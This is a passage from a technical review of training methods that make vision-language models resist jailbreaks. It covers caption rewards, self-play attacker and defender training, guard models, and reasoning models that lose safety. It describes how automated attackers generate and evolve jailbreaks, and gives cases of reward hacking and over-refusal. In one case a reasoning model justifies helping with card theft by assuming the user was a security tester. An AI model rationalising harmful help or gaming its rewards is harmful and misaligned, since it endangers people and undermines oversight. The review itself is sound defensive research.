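|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 51.22 | 41.99 | 45.98 |
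| 2B-Base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 45.40 |
| 4B | 57.00 | 50.43 | 57.06 |
| 4B-Base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 59.39 |

The paper's headline gains, which range from 3.7 to 19.0 points, are the differences between the last two columns. For the ordinary 4B model, writing captions lowered safety before training, and training only brought it back to the level of a direct answer. The ordinary 2B model ended less safe than it began. SafeCap clearly helped the Base models, but a developer with an instruction-trained model would have gained almost no safety from it.

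In the ablation, removing the answer reward lowered safety by 6.49 points. Removing the caption reward lowered safety less, by 2.53 points, but also lowered the score on visual tasks by 2.41 points.

There is also reason to doubt that the caption reward works as its design suggests. The 4B-Base VLM became safer after training, but the frozen text-only model's safety score fell from 42.80 when it answered from captions the VLM wrote before training to 39.62 when it answered from captions written afterwards.

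### Choosing what to reward

| Method | Rewarded apart from the final answer | What checks it | Evidence from the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGRPO | Verdicts on image, text and combination | Fixed labels from GPT-5 | Safety falls without the tag reward |
| SaFeR-VLM | Quality and safety of the reasoning | A 7B reward model | Adds 5.3 points to the answer reward |
| Think-Reflect-Revise | Safety of the first answer, at a low weight | A safety reward model | Tests training stages, not reward terms |
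| SafeCap | A detailed caption that leads to the same safety decision | A frozen language model and a judge | Adds 2.5 points to the other rewards |

Labels take the least computing to use once they exist, and a program can check a model's verdict against them without error. They are also the most rigid, because a correct verdict earns the same credit whatever the model's reasons. A reward model can grade those reasons, but it makes mistakes and needs much more computing. SaFeR-VLM reserved two of its eight processors for the reward model.

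Revision relies least on the model recognising danger in the input, so it suits attacks that hide the request. A caption reward needs no safety labels, but it depends on a language model that can recognise danger in text.

The papers' scores cannot be used to rank the methods because the papers measure safety differently, even on the same benchmark. On SIUO, one averages safety grades, another counts only ideal refusals, and a third counts safe responses.

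Ma and colleagues ran one matched comparison, training Qwen3.5-4B-Base with both SafeCap and SafeGRPO on SafeTag-VL-3K for 200 steps. SafeCap scored 55.06 for safety when it wrote captions, and SafeGRPO scored 44.98 when it answered directly. When both answered directly, SafeCap's safety lead shrank to 1.88 points (46.86 against 44.98), and SafeGRPO scored higher on visual tasks (52.11 against 49.19).

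The test conditions seem to favour SafeCap, which used its own caption format. As the paper describes them, neither condition supplies SafeGRPO's five-step prompt. Rong and colleagues also designed SafeGRPO for models that already reason well, and a Base model may earn too little reward at first to learn much from it.

### The cost in tokens

A model that reasons about safety has to write more for every request, including harmless ones. Weng and colleagues, who give the clearest figures, found that the average response grew from 194 to 978 tokens on FigStep and from 492 to 1,380 on MML-Mirror. They call the overhead moderate because their model used roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as comparable safety-reasoning models, which also write long responses.

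The fivefold increase is the relevant number for an operator whose current model answers directly. The user also has to wait for the hidden first answer and the reflection before seeing anything. These averages were measured on attacks and could be different for ordinary requests.

SafeCap adds much less overhead, lengthening the 4B-Base model's responses by about 100 tokens. SafeGRPO starts from models that already write out their thinking, so operators of such models have already accepted much of the overhead. A separate guard model may add less overhead than a long safety analysis inside the VLM, since GuardReasoner-Omni's outputs averaged 177 tokens. But if the guard checks responses, the VLM must still generate one first.

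### Whether the written analysis controls the answer

All of these methods assume that what the model writes first affects what it writes next. One of SafeCap's examples shows how this assumption can fail. The user supplies a picture of a pistol and a screenshot of an online marketplace, and asks how to buy the gun there. Before training, the model correctly wrote in its caption that the site resembled a market for illicit goods, but then gave eleven steps for buying it. After training, its caption contained much the same warning signs, but the model responded to them by refusing.

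The scores show a similar pattern. The trained 4B-Base model scored 59.39 for safety when it wrote a caption and 50.77 when it answered directly, so the caption helps. But the same model scored 38.31 on direct answers before training, so more than half of the total gain remains without a caption. Much of the new caution must be in the weights and does not depend on the caption.

*Teach to Reason Safely* identifies two ways reasoning can weaken safety. The model may rely less on the image as it reasons, and its awareness of danger may fade along the chain of reasoning. Either could lead to a final answer that contradicts an early, correct verdict. SafeGRPO addresses this with a behaviour reward for giving a correct verdict and taking the matching action together. SaFeR-VLM scores the reasoning and the answer separately and adds the scores, so a good score on one can partly make up for a poor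 score on the other.

A researcher could test directly whether the model's safety verdict causes it to refuse by changing only the verdict. If they replaced "unsafe" with "safe" in SafeGRPO's combined tag and the model still refused, the tag would reflect the decision to refuse without causing it. The ablations in these papers don't test this because they remove rewards or training stages.

A program can read SafeGRPO's tags before the model answers, so an operator could block any response that follows an "unsafe" verdict on the combination of image and text. This would stop the model from helping after it has recognised a danger, but it wouldn't correct a wrong verdict.

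## Training the defender against an attacker that also learns

SafeGRPO, SaFeR-VLM and the other reasoning methods train on prompts that their developers collected in advance. Once a model handles those prompts well, it learns little more from them, and GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that are all correct refusals. Attackers can still try attacks that the collection doesn't include.

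Several groups generate the training prompts with an attacker that searches for whatever currently defeats the defender. The successful attacks become the defender's next training data. When the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker stops earning reward for it and has to find another.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

The clearest statement of the idea concerns text-only models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender:

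1. The model receives a seed prompt, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. As attacker, it rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become stealthier, and a harmless one should look suspicious while remaining innocent.
3. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without access to the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A guard model, WildGuard, labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, does the same for the answer, and checks whether the answer is a refusal.
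5. REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO with no value network, updates the model on both roles.

The defender gains or loses a fixed amount according to whether its answer is harmful, and another according to whether it refused when it should have. With both amounts set to 1 for illustration, the totals are:

| Prompt, as labelled | Answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
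| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful help | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total reward, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. Refusing everything is therefore a losing strategy for the defender. The attacker is also rewarded for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles are rewarded for using the required format.

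Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker settled on a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, and wrote variations on a "disinformation campaign" even when the seeds were about other subjects. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. This supports the central claim that an attacker keeps searching for new tactics when the defender keeps changing.

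The benefit of self-play to the defender varies by model and test. On disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after reinforcement learning without an attacker, and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions were also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality. For the 7B model, self-play lowered the rate from 56.6% to 48.9% on the same test, but made almost no difference on the jailbreaks in HarmBench, another safety benchmark (15.9% without an attacker, 16.1% with one).

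The models without an attacker also seem to have trained on plain requests, since the 26,000 seeds were undisguised. Part of the gain could therefore come from practising on disguised prompts of any kind. A comparison with a model trained on a large, fixed set of jailbreaks would show how much the attacker's learning adds.

#### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They treat training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the defender's average reward when the attacker follows strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows $\pi_D$. The attacker tries to make it small and the defender tries to make it large:

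$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\,V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores from 0 to 1. A plain refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely.

The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that some prompt gets an unsafe answer from the equilibrium defender. An attacker who sent only that prompt would bring the defender's average reward down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could raise its average to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the game was at equilibrium.

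The reasoning is valid, but it depends on its assumptions. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that the reward model fails to detect. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. To account for the format and intent rewards, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as limits on what each player may do. The guarantee then covers only attackers who stay within those limits, which real attackers have no reason to do.

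The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models normally sample their answers. Suppose a defender gives harmful help 10% of the time on some prompt and receives a reward of 0.5 for each of its other answers. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is more than it would get by refusing, so the proof's contradiction no longer follows. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *MAGIC*, noting that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be the best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, every answer such a defender might give is safe. They add that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

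The reward used in training also departs from the theorem. In the last row of the table, a harmful answer earns 0 if the guard model judged the prompt harmless, the same as or better than a refusal, whereas the theorem requires −1. A well-disguised jailbreak is such a prompt, so the penalty is weakest for the attacks the defender most needs to learn to refuse.

#### Why training may stop short of equilibrium

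The theorem describes an endpoint, and Liu and colleagues state that it does not guarantee training will reach it. Two players who keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies without settling, like rock-paper-scissors players who always counter the opponent's last move. The defender also learns only from prompts the attacker writes. If the attacker's prompts become less varied, many kinds of prompt go untested, and the defender can look perfect in training while remaining weak against them.

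Attacks commonly lose variety as the attacker trains. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found this tendency when they trained text-only attackers and defenders with GRPO. Two recent techniques meant to prevent it did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that the defender may then be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

Self-RedTeam's models had not reached the theoretical equilibrium after 200 training steps. Self-play made the 7B model considerably safer, cutting the success rate of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal, from 30.5% to 18.5%. At equilibrium that rate would be close to zero, provided the judges agreed.

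### SecTOW: two vision-language models taking turns

Dai and colleagues applied the idea to VLMs in SecTOW, with separate attacker and defender models that both start from Qwen2-VL-7B. Using two models takes more memory, but it avoids a problem Wen and colleagues see in Self-RedTeam, where the attacker's and defender's opposite goals produce conflicting updates to the same weights.

The training data are 2,000 jailbreak examples from VLGuard and about 16,700 ordinary image-text pairs. Dai and colleagues divided both sets into three parts, one for each round. Training begins with the two cold starts described earlier, and the attacker already uses GRPO at this stage.

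Each round then has four stages:

1. The attacker trains with GRPO against the current defender. It receives an image and either writes a new harmful query about it or refines an existing jailbreak.
2. The trained attacker generates a large batch of queries.
3. A filter tries each query on the defender $n$ times and keeps those that obtain an unsafe answer at least half the time.
4. The defender trains with GRPO on the surviving queries and an equal number of ordinary image-text pairs.

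The next round starts from the updated attacker and defender.

#### Two rewards that are not opposites

The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = S_{\text{attack}}\times S_{\text{format}}$$

$S_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if the guard model Llama Guard 3 classifies the defender's answer as unsafe, and $S_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the attacker puts its reasoning and its query in the required places. If either condition fails, the reward is 0.

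The defender's reward doesn't require a judge. A list of refusal phrases determines whether the defender refused, and the defender earns 1 if that matches the label. The developers therefore don't have to write a reference answer for every new attack, which makes generated data easy to use. But if Llama Guard misclassifies harmless answers as unsafe, a harmless query can pass the filter and train the defender to refuse it.

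Unlike Self-RedTeam, SecTOW is not a zero-sum game, so the equilibrium theorem doesn't apply to SecTOW as designed. If the defender responds to a jailbreak with harmless advice but no stock refusal phrase, both players get a reward of 0. The attacker also gets no reward for provoking needless refusals, so only the ordinary training pairs and a stopping rule limit over-refusal.

The filter also fits GRPO imperfectly because it has no upper limit on attack success. It keeps queries that defeat the defender every time, and these don't produce the groups of mixed successes and failures that GRPO learns from. The defender can therefore learn little from the attacks it most needs to resist.

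#### When to stop

Both players can earn reward in unhelpful ways, the attacker by repeating one successful query and the defender by refusing too much. Dai and colleagues watch for each problem on validation data. For $N$ generated queries $q_1,\dots,q_N$, the attacker's diversity is the average difference between pairs:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(q_i,q_j)\big)$$

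Training stops if diversity falls 10% below its initial value, or if the defender refuses 5% of harmless inputs.

An open-source text-matching tool computes the similarity, so the score mostly reflects wording. An attacker could reword the same trick many times and still appear diverse. Counting tactics, as Self-RedTeam does, would be more likely to reveal this. The rule also ends the contest when the attacker runs short of new material, which prevents damage but doesn't restart the search for new weaknesses.

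#### Results over three rounds

The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-7B, in per cent. The first three rows are attack success rates. The last two show needless refusals and accuracy, both on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about images.

| Test | Before training | Plain SFT | Cold start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 67.26 | 13.99 | 42.82 | 5.22 | 4.25 | 2.98 |
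| JailBreakV-28k | 19.18 | 0.62 | 11.99 | 2.61 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| FigStep | 33.20 | 0.20 | 15.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| MMMU refusals | 0.00 | 20.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| MMMU accuracy | 54.11 | 52.67 | 54.00 | 54.44 | 54.00 | 54.22 |

SecTOW's main advantage over plain SFT is that it makes the model safer without making it refuse ordinary questions. Plain SFT did about as well on JailBreakV-28k and FigStep, but the resulting model refused a fifth of the MMMU questions, compared with 0.78% for SecTOW. MOSSBench, which includes toy weapons and protest posters, would be a more demanding test, because MMMU's exam questions rarely look dangerous.

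Most of the improvement came in the first round, which cut the MM-SafetyBench rate by 37.6 percentage points from the cold start. The next two rounds together cut it by only another 2.2 points, though they more than halved the JailBreakV-28k rate.

Dai and colleagues also list published results for MIRage, which trains the same base model on a fixed set of multi-image safety examples. MIRage reached 3.20% on MM-SafetyBench, close to SecTOW's 2.98%, so training on a good fixed dataset can nearly match training against a learning attacker on at least one benchmark. On a smaller version of JailBreakV-28k, SecTOW was clearly better, at 0.71% against MIRage's 6.07%.

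#### What the ablations isolate

Without the rule that stops the defender from becoming too cautious, needless refusals on MMMU rose to 13.33%. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 3.23%, slightly higher than with the rule, so the extra refusals did not make the defender safer.

Removing the attacker's diversity check did far more damage. The rate on MM-SafetyBench ended at 37.40%, not much better than the cold start's 42.82%, and needless refusals reached 10.33%. This was a case of reward hacking, since the attacker earned high rewards during training with repetitive queries from which the defender learned little.

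The experiment labelled as removing the iteration has the same results as the first round. It still includes a trained attacker, so it measures only the value of later rounds. Dai and colleagues do not report a defender trained with GRPO on the original 2,000 jailbreaks alone, so it is unclear whether the gain over SFT comes from the attacker, reinforcement learning, or the equal share of ordinary examples.

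### CEMMA: an attacker that evolves by search

An attacker can adapt without any change to its weights. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, describe CEMMA, which treats attack prompts as a population that evolves. The images stay fixed. A judge scores the defender's answers, the most successful prompts become parents, and a language model, Qwen3-Max, writes their offspring in three ways:

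- Mutation rewords a prompt while keeping its purpose.
- Crossover applies the structure of a successful prompt to another request.
- Differential evolution compares a successful prompt with a failed one and applies the difference to a third.

Against a fixed commercial model, Qwen-VL-Plus, this search raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 38.60% for the starting prompts to 75.86%, or to 78.60% when GPT-5 wrote the offspring. Mutation alone soon stopped making progress, so much of the attacker's strength came from moving tactics between types of attack.

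CEMMA's defender doesn't use reinforcement learning either. After each of three generations, CEMMA archives the successful attacks and rewrites the defender's unsafe answers as refusals. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the defender to imitate these refusals, with harmless conversations making up 90% of the training mixture. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

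Shi and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the original, unevolved attacks. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on sources they classify as outside the training distribution.

| Model | Training | MML-WR | Related-image attacks | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 62.5 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| | Fixed attacks | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| | CEMMA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
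| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| | Fixed attacks | 0.0 | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| | CEMMA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 |

CEMMA was at least as good everywhere, and it did not increase refusals of harmless requests on Qwen3-VL. But fine-tuning on fixed attacks had already removed most of the danger from the first two sources, and those sources were not entirely new. The training attacks included other examples of the related-image method, as well as MML-Mirror, which is closely related to MML-WR. VLGuard's unsafe requests are a stronger test of generalisation, and CEMMA led there by 8.1 points on Qwen3-VL and 5.3 on LLaVA.

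The samples seem to be small. The two trained Qwen3-VL models' failure rates on VLGuard, 13.2% and 5.1%, match 5 failures in 38 and 2 in 39, and chance could easily produce that difference. The results fit what Shi and colleagues predicted, but it would take a larger test to establish how much the evolving attacks help.

The more persuasive evidence of a benefit came from tests with AdaShield, an instruction to be cautious that is added to the model's prompt. With AdaShield, the model trained on fixed attacks refused 40% of harmless requests, while the CEMMA model refused 7.5%. Attacks from the unfamiliar sources succeeded 1.25% of the time against each model. If the pattern holds on larger samples, evolved attacks may teach a model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, without reinforcement learning for either the attacker or the defender.

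### Attackers that change the image

SecTOW's attacker can examine an image and write a query that exploits it, but cannot alter the image. CEMMA has the same restriction, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. They kept images fixed because editing both image and text would greatly enlarge the search and could change the meaning of a request unpredictably. Neither method therefore trains the defender against an attacker that learns to draw text in a picture, hide an object or adjust pixels.

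A defender may also learn to resist some attacks that its attacker cannot produce. SecTOW's defender blocked every FigStep attack, although its attacker could not create new typographic images. But FigStep is a fixed, well-known set, and plain SFT also blocked nearly all of it.

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* that an image-editing attacker can be trained. Their method, AOT, targets mistakes in perception, not jailbreaks. A typical question is where one object is in relation to another, and the attacker edits the scene to make the defender answer wrongly.

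The attacker is the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, trained with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. An edit gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the objects in the question intact and the defender answers wrongly twice in a row. It gets 0.2 if the objects are intact but the attack fails, and 0 if it damages the objects, so that the attacker can't win by erasing what the defender needs to see. The defender, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trains on the edited images with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and is rewarded mostly for answering correctly.

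The attacker's supervised training contained only examples of adding objects. During reinforcement learning, the attacker also began to remove objects, replace them and make changes too faint to notice. A jailbreak attacker that can similarly go beyond its supervised examples could plausibly find visual tricks missing from existing benchmarks.

AOT also avoids the weakness in SecTOW's filter. It tests the defender on each edited image ten times and keeps the images that the defender gets right three to seven times. When Bao and colleagues trained only on the hardest images, accuracy on VStar, a test of detailed visual perception, was 73.11%, compared with 77.31% for this balanced selection.

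Over three rounds, accuracy on VStar rose from 71.01% to 80.25%. Training on the unedited images alone reached 74.79%, so the attacker seems to account for a little over half of the gain. On HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images, the full method scored 72.38%, only slightly above the 71.75% from training on the unedited images alone.

AOT's questions have known answers, so a program can check whether an attack has worked. Bao and colleagues describe open-ended tasks, where success is a matter of judgement, as a significant challenge. Adapting AOT to jailbreaks would require a new dataset, a judge to decide whether the answer was harmful, and a check that the edited image and text still expressed a harmful request.

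### No fresh attacker for the finished defender

SecTOW's attacker improves during training. Its revisions of JailBreakV-28k prompts succeeded 33.93% of the time after one round and 55.09% after three, compared with 19.18% for the original prompts. Dai and colleagues measured these rates on the undefended Qwen2-VL-7B, so the results show that the attacker learned to write better jailbreaks in general, but not how often it could still defeat the final defender.

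Even that attacker would be an incomplete test, because it was trained alongside the defender, which has therefore been trained against the kinds of attack it tends to use. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the frozen final defender, might find a weakness that the original training never exposed.

None of the three multimodal papers reports this experiment. SecTOW and CEMMA test their final defenders on existing attacks, and AOT uses standard perception benchmarks. Liu and colleagues come closer by running PAIR and two other adaptive attacks on their finished text models, but these attacks revise prompts without training an attacker's weights. SecTOW already has the attacker, judge and finished defender needed for the stronger test. A useful report would give the new attacker's success rate as training continues, since a low rate after a few steps might only mean that the attacker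 needed more training.

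## Whether reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning

SecTOW's advantage over plain SFT may come as much from its training data as from reinforcement learning, and the same may be true of most of the methods described so far. SFT is simpler and cheaper, so a developer needs to know what reinforcement learning adds.

### Two explanations for the same gains

Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that SFT distorts a model by making it imitate. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, point out that the example answers in SFT usually come from people or other models, so they differ from what the model would write itself. Forcing the model to match them word for word can damage its existing knowledge. The model may also learn a stock refusal and use it on harmless requests. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the probabilities of answers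 the model already produces. *AlphaAlign* (2025) goes further, training text-only models to reason about safety without any supervised examples of such reasoning.

Sceptics can reply that the gain could come from changes that often accompany reinforcement learning, such as better data, a cold start or a rule for stopping early. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), also on text models, describes its supervised stage as a stable foundation for the GRPO that follows. In GuardReasoner-Omni, GRPO raised F1 by only about one point over SFT.

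### SafeGuard-VL: the same images under different rules

Piao and colleagues trained a guard called SafeGuard-VL, which receives an image and a written safety rulebook and decides whether the rulebook allows the image. They built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages of training.

The supervised stage teaches the guard only to describe harmful images. Qwen2.5-VL captioned about 100,000 images from the internet, often leaving out the disturbing parts. A more permissive model, Gemma 27B, then added the missing details while changing as little else as possible. The guard learns to classify images in the second stage, where GRPO rewards it for labelling an image correctly under a given rulebook.

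The table shows F1 scores on UnsafeBench, a test of classifying images as safe or unsafe, and average scores on four general tests of visual understanding.

| Training | UnsafeBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.71 | 56.92 |
| SFT without the added details | 53.22 | 54.51 |
| SFT with the added details | 66.96 | 53.37 |
| SFT with the added details, then GRPO | 72.16 | 53.09 |

SFT produced about five-sixths of the total gain. Improving the captions alone added 13.7 points, while GRPO added 5.2. Some of those 5.2 points may not come from reinforcement learning, because the second stage also introduced the first safe-or-unsafe labels. Another round of SFT on the same labels would have been a useful control.

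#### Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage

Piao and colleagues also ran GRPO alone on the data that another group had used to train QwenGuard-7B by SFT.

| Model | LlavaGuard test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 57.08 | 41.71 | 48.68 | 56.92 |
| QwenGuard-7B (SFT) | 84.57 | 43.56 | 32.76 | 35.98 |
| SafeGuard-VL (GRPO only) | 71.78 | 62.39 | 45.59 | 57.02 |

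QwenGuard did best on the test that comes with its own training data, but the GRPO model did much better on the others. QwenGuard's general score was low partly because it tends to give safety assessments even when the question asks for something else. In one example, it was asked for the number of incoming cars and replied with a safety assessment of the street. The GRPO model could still follow ordinary instructions, which is an advantage. However, another team trained QwenGuard, so the two training runs may differ in more than the algorithm.

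#### SafeEditBench

SafeEditBench measures whether a guard can apply rulebooks it did not see in training. Piao and colleagues took harmful images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. The rest of the scene stays the same, so a guard can't rely on a picture's overall appearance.

Human annotators then labelled 62 pairs under five rulebooks written by Gemini. L1 permits everything in the set, while L5 forbids even a kiss and classes 59% of the images as unsafe. The score is F1, except under L1, where it is accuracy because no image is unsafe.

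On this test, the model scored slightly lower after GRPO on the original data (45.59) than it did without training (48.68). Training on edited pairs raised the score to 49.43, less than a point above the untrained model. Piao and colleagues give no SafeEditBench score for the full two-stage guard. The benchmark therefore offers little evidence that reinforcement learning taught the guard to follow unfamiliar rules, though GRPO reduced performance less than SFT had reduced QwenGuard's.

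A more direct experiment trained the same model with either SFT or GRPO under one of five rulebooks, then tested it under all five. The table gives the score under the training rulebook and the unweighted average of the scores under the other four.

| Training rulebook | SFT, same rules | GRPO, same rules | SFT, other rules | GRPO, other rules | Untrained, other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 | 48.1 | 49.8 |
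| L4 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| L5 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 44.1 |

Under L1, every training label is "safe", and SFT produced a guard that passes everything. GRPO avoided this collapse but barely learned the rule, since the untrained model already scored 47.5 under L1. With L4 or L5, the two methods did about equally well on unfamiliar rulebooks, and neither clearly beat the untrained model. So GRPO's main advantage here was that it changed the model less. This protects a developer with one-sided training data, but it does not show that reinforcement learning generalises.

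### PPO against a fixed template

*Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) compared PPO, SFT and DPO more evenly. Its dataset contains 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as hate symbols and self-harm. LLaVA-7B picked the correct concept from four options 93% of the time. But when asked questions such as whether an image was safe for social media, it recognised only 37% of the images as unsafe. When given the concept in words instead, it recognised 94.5% as unsafe.

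To close this gap, Qu and colleagues rewarded the VLM's own answers. A small text classifier, RoBERTa, classifies each answer by whether it calls the image safe or unsafe. The reward is higher when this matches the image's label, with a bonus for length to discourage a bare "No". PPO also includes the usual drift penalty and a term that encourages varied answers. Qu and colleagues used no cold start, which LLaVA probably didn't need because it already gave enough correct answers to earn some reward.

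The SFT baseline learned to imitate a fixed template that stated whether the image was safe, named the concept and called it harmful or harmless. Qu and colleagues used a template because GPT-4V often refused to discuss the images. DPO trained the model to prefer the correct version of the template to the opposite one. All three methods used the same added weights (LoRA), batch size and number of epochs, but each had its own tuned learning rate.

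| Method | Unsafe images correct (%) | Safe images correct (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 96.2 | 0.708 |
| SFT | 97.4 | 98.0 | 0.558 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 98.3 | 0.656 |
| PPO | 88.4 | 92.2 | 0.687 |

SFT made fewer mistakes of both kinds than PPO. SFT wrongly flagged 2% of the safe images, while PPO wrongly flagged 7.8%, about twice the untrained model's rate. On this evidence, supervised training does not always make a model too cautious.

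PPO did better than SFT outside the training task. On SMID, a separate set of morally positive and negative images, accuracy was 67.4% before training, 63.0% after SFT and 71.8% after PPO. PPO also led on a set of sexual images, by less than a point. Human evaluators rated how informative the answers were, giving PPO an average of 4.68 out of 5 and SFT 1.98.

The template explains much of the contrast in style, because a model trained on one short formula tends to give short, formulaic answers. It may also explain some of the loss in general ability. A fairer baseline could have used the same classifier to select LLaVA's own correct answers for SFT. That would have tested whether the benefit came from PPO or from training on more natural text.

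### When training for reasoning weakens safety

Reinforcement learning improves whatever earns reward. Most of it does not reward refusing harmful requests, and developers often use it to improve mathematics or visual reasoning instead. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, measured how this can affect a VLM's defences. On Hades, which combines harmful instructions with generated, typographic or perturbed images, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% on R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

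The test is strict because an attack counts as a success if any of three sampled responses contains harmful content, in the reasoning or the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to fail, but a gap of 50 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

#### Recovering safety in the first few steps

Ghosal and colleagues then tried to restore safety without retraining. Their method, SafeThink, works as follows:

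1. Llama Guard 3 scores each reasoning step as the model writes it.
2. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step and inserts the words "Wait, think safely".
3. The model continues from there.

The attack success rate on R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Across five reasoning models, the average rate fell from 44.01% to 5.30%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, barely changed (63.51% before, 63.46% after). R1-Onevision took slightly longer per query, 8.02 seconds instead of 7.62.

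The timing of the intervention mattered most. When Ghosal and colleagues intervened only in the first one to three steps, the attack success rate dropped sharply, and later interventions added little. They conclude that the model forms a harmful plan early and then elaborates on it. The experiment shows that early correction is enough, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the problem starts in those early steps.

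The wording of the phrase also mattered. "Wait, think again" did not bring the reasoning above the safety threshold, so a pause alone was not enough. Drawing 20 candidate steps without the phrase and choosing the safest also failed to reach the threshold. These models still seem able to reason safely, but jailbreaks make them very unlikely to do so. MathVista does not test borderline requests, so its stable scores don't rule out an increase in needless refusals.

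#### Reinforcement learning is not the only cause

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the loss to reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy over safety. But in their review of earlier work, they describe two of the models they tested, LlamaV-o1 and LLaVA-CoT, as having been trained on reasoning examples with supervised learning. LlamaV-o1 was among the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 63.33% on JailBreakV-28k.

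Text-only models show the same pattern. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models trained with SFT, reinforcement learning or both. On 313 plainly harmful prompts, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. The reasoning models often produced justifications for helping. When asked how to steal customers' card details, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yet when asked to classify the same prompts, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% unsafe.

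Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's supervised training restored its refusal rate to more than 95%. The lack of safety data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

#### The case that rewards for correct answers preserve safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They report that text models rewarded for correct mathematics or code kept or improved their safety. Their theory treats an answer as following one of several reasoning paths $r$. For an input $x$, the best policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ chooses paths with probability

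$$p^{*}(r|x) = \frac{e^{g_x(r)/\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r|x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $g_x(r)$ is the path's chance of a correct answer, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its probability before training, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore favours successful paths. If success is statistically independent of safety, this reweighting leaves the average safety unchanged.

The result is correct under its assumptions, but it describes the ideal policy for each input separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its response to a harmful request that never appeared in training. Neither the reward nor the drift penalty would measure that change.

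Cho and colleagues also bound the change in safety when independence fails, using the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between two distributions:

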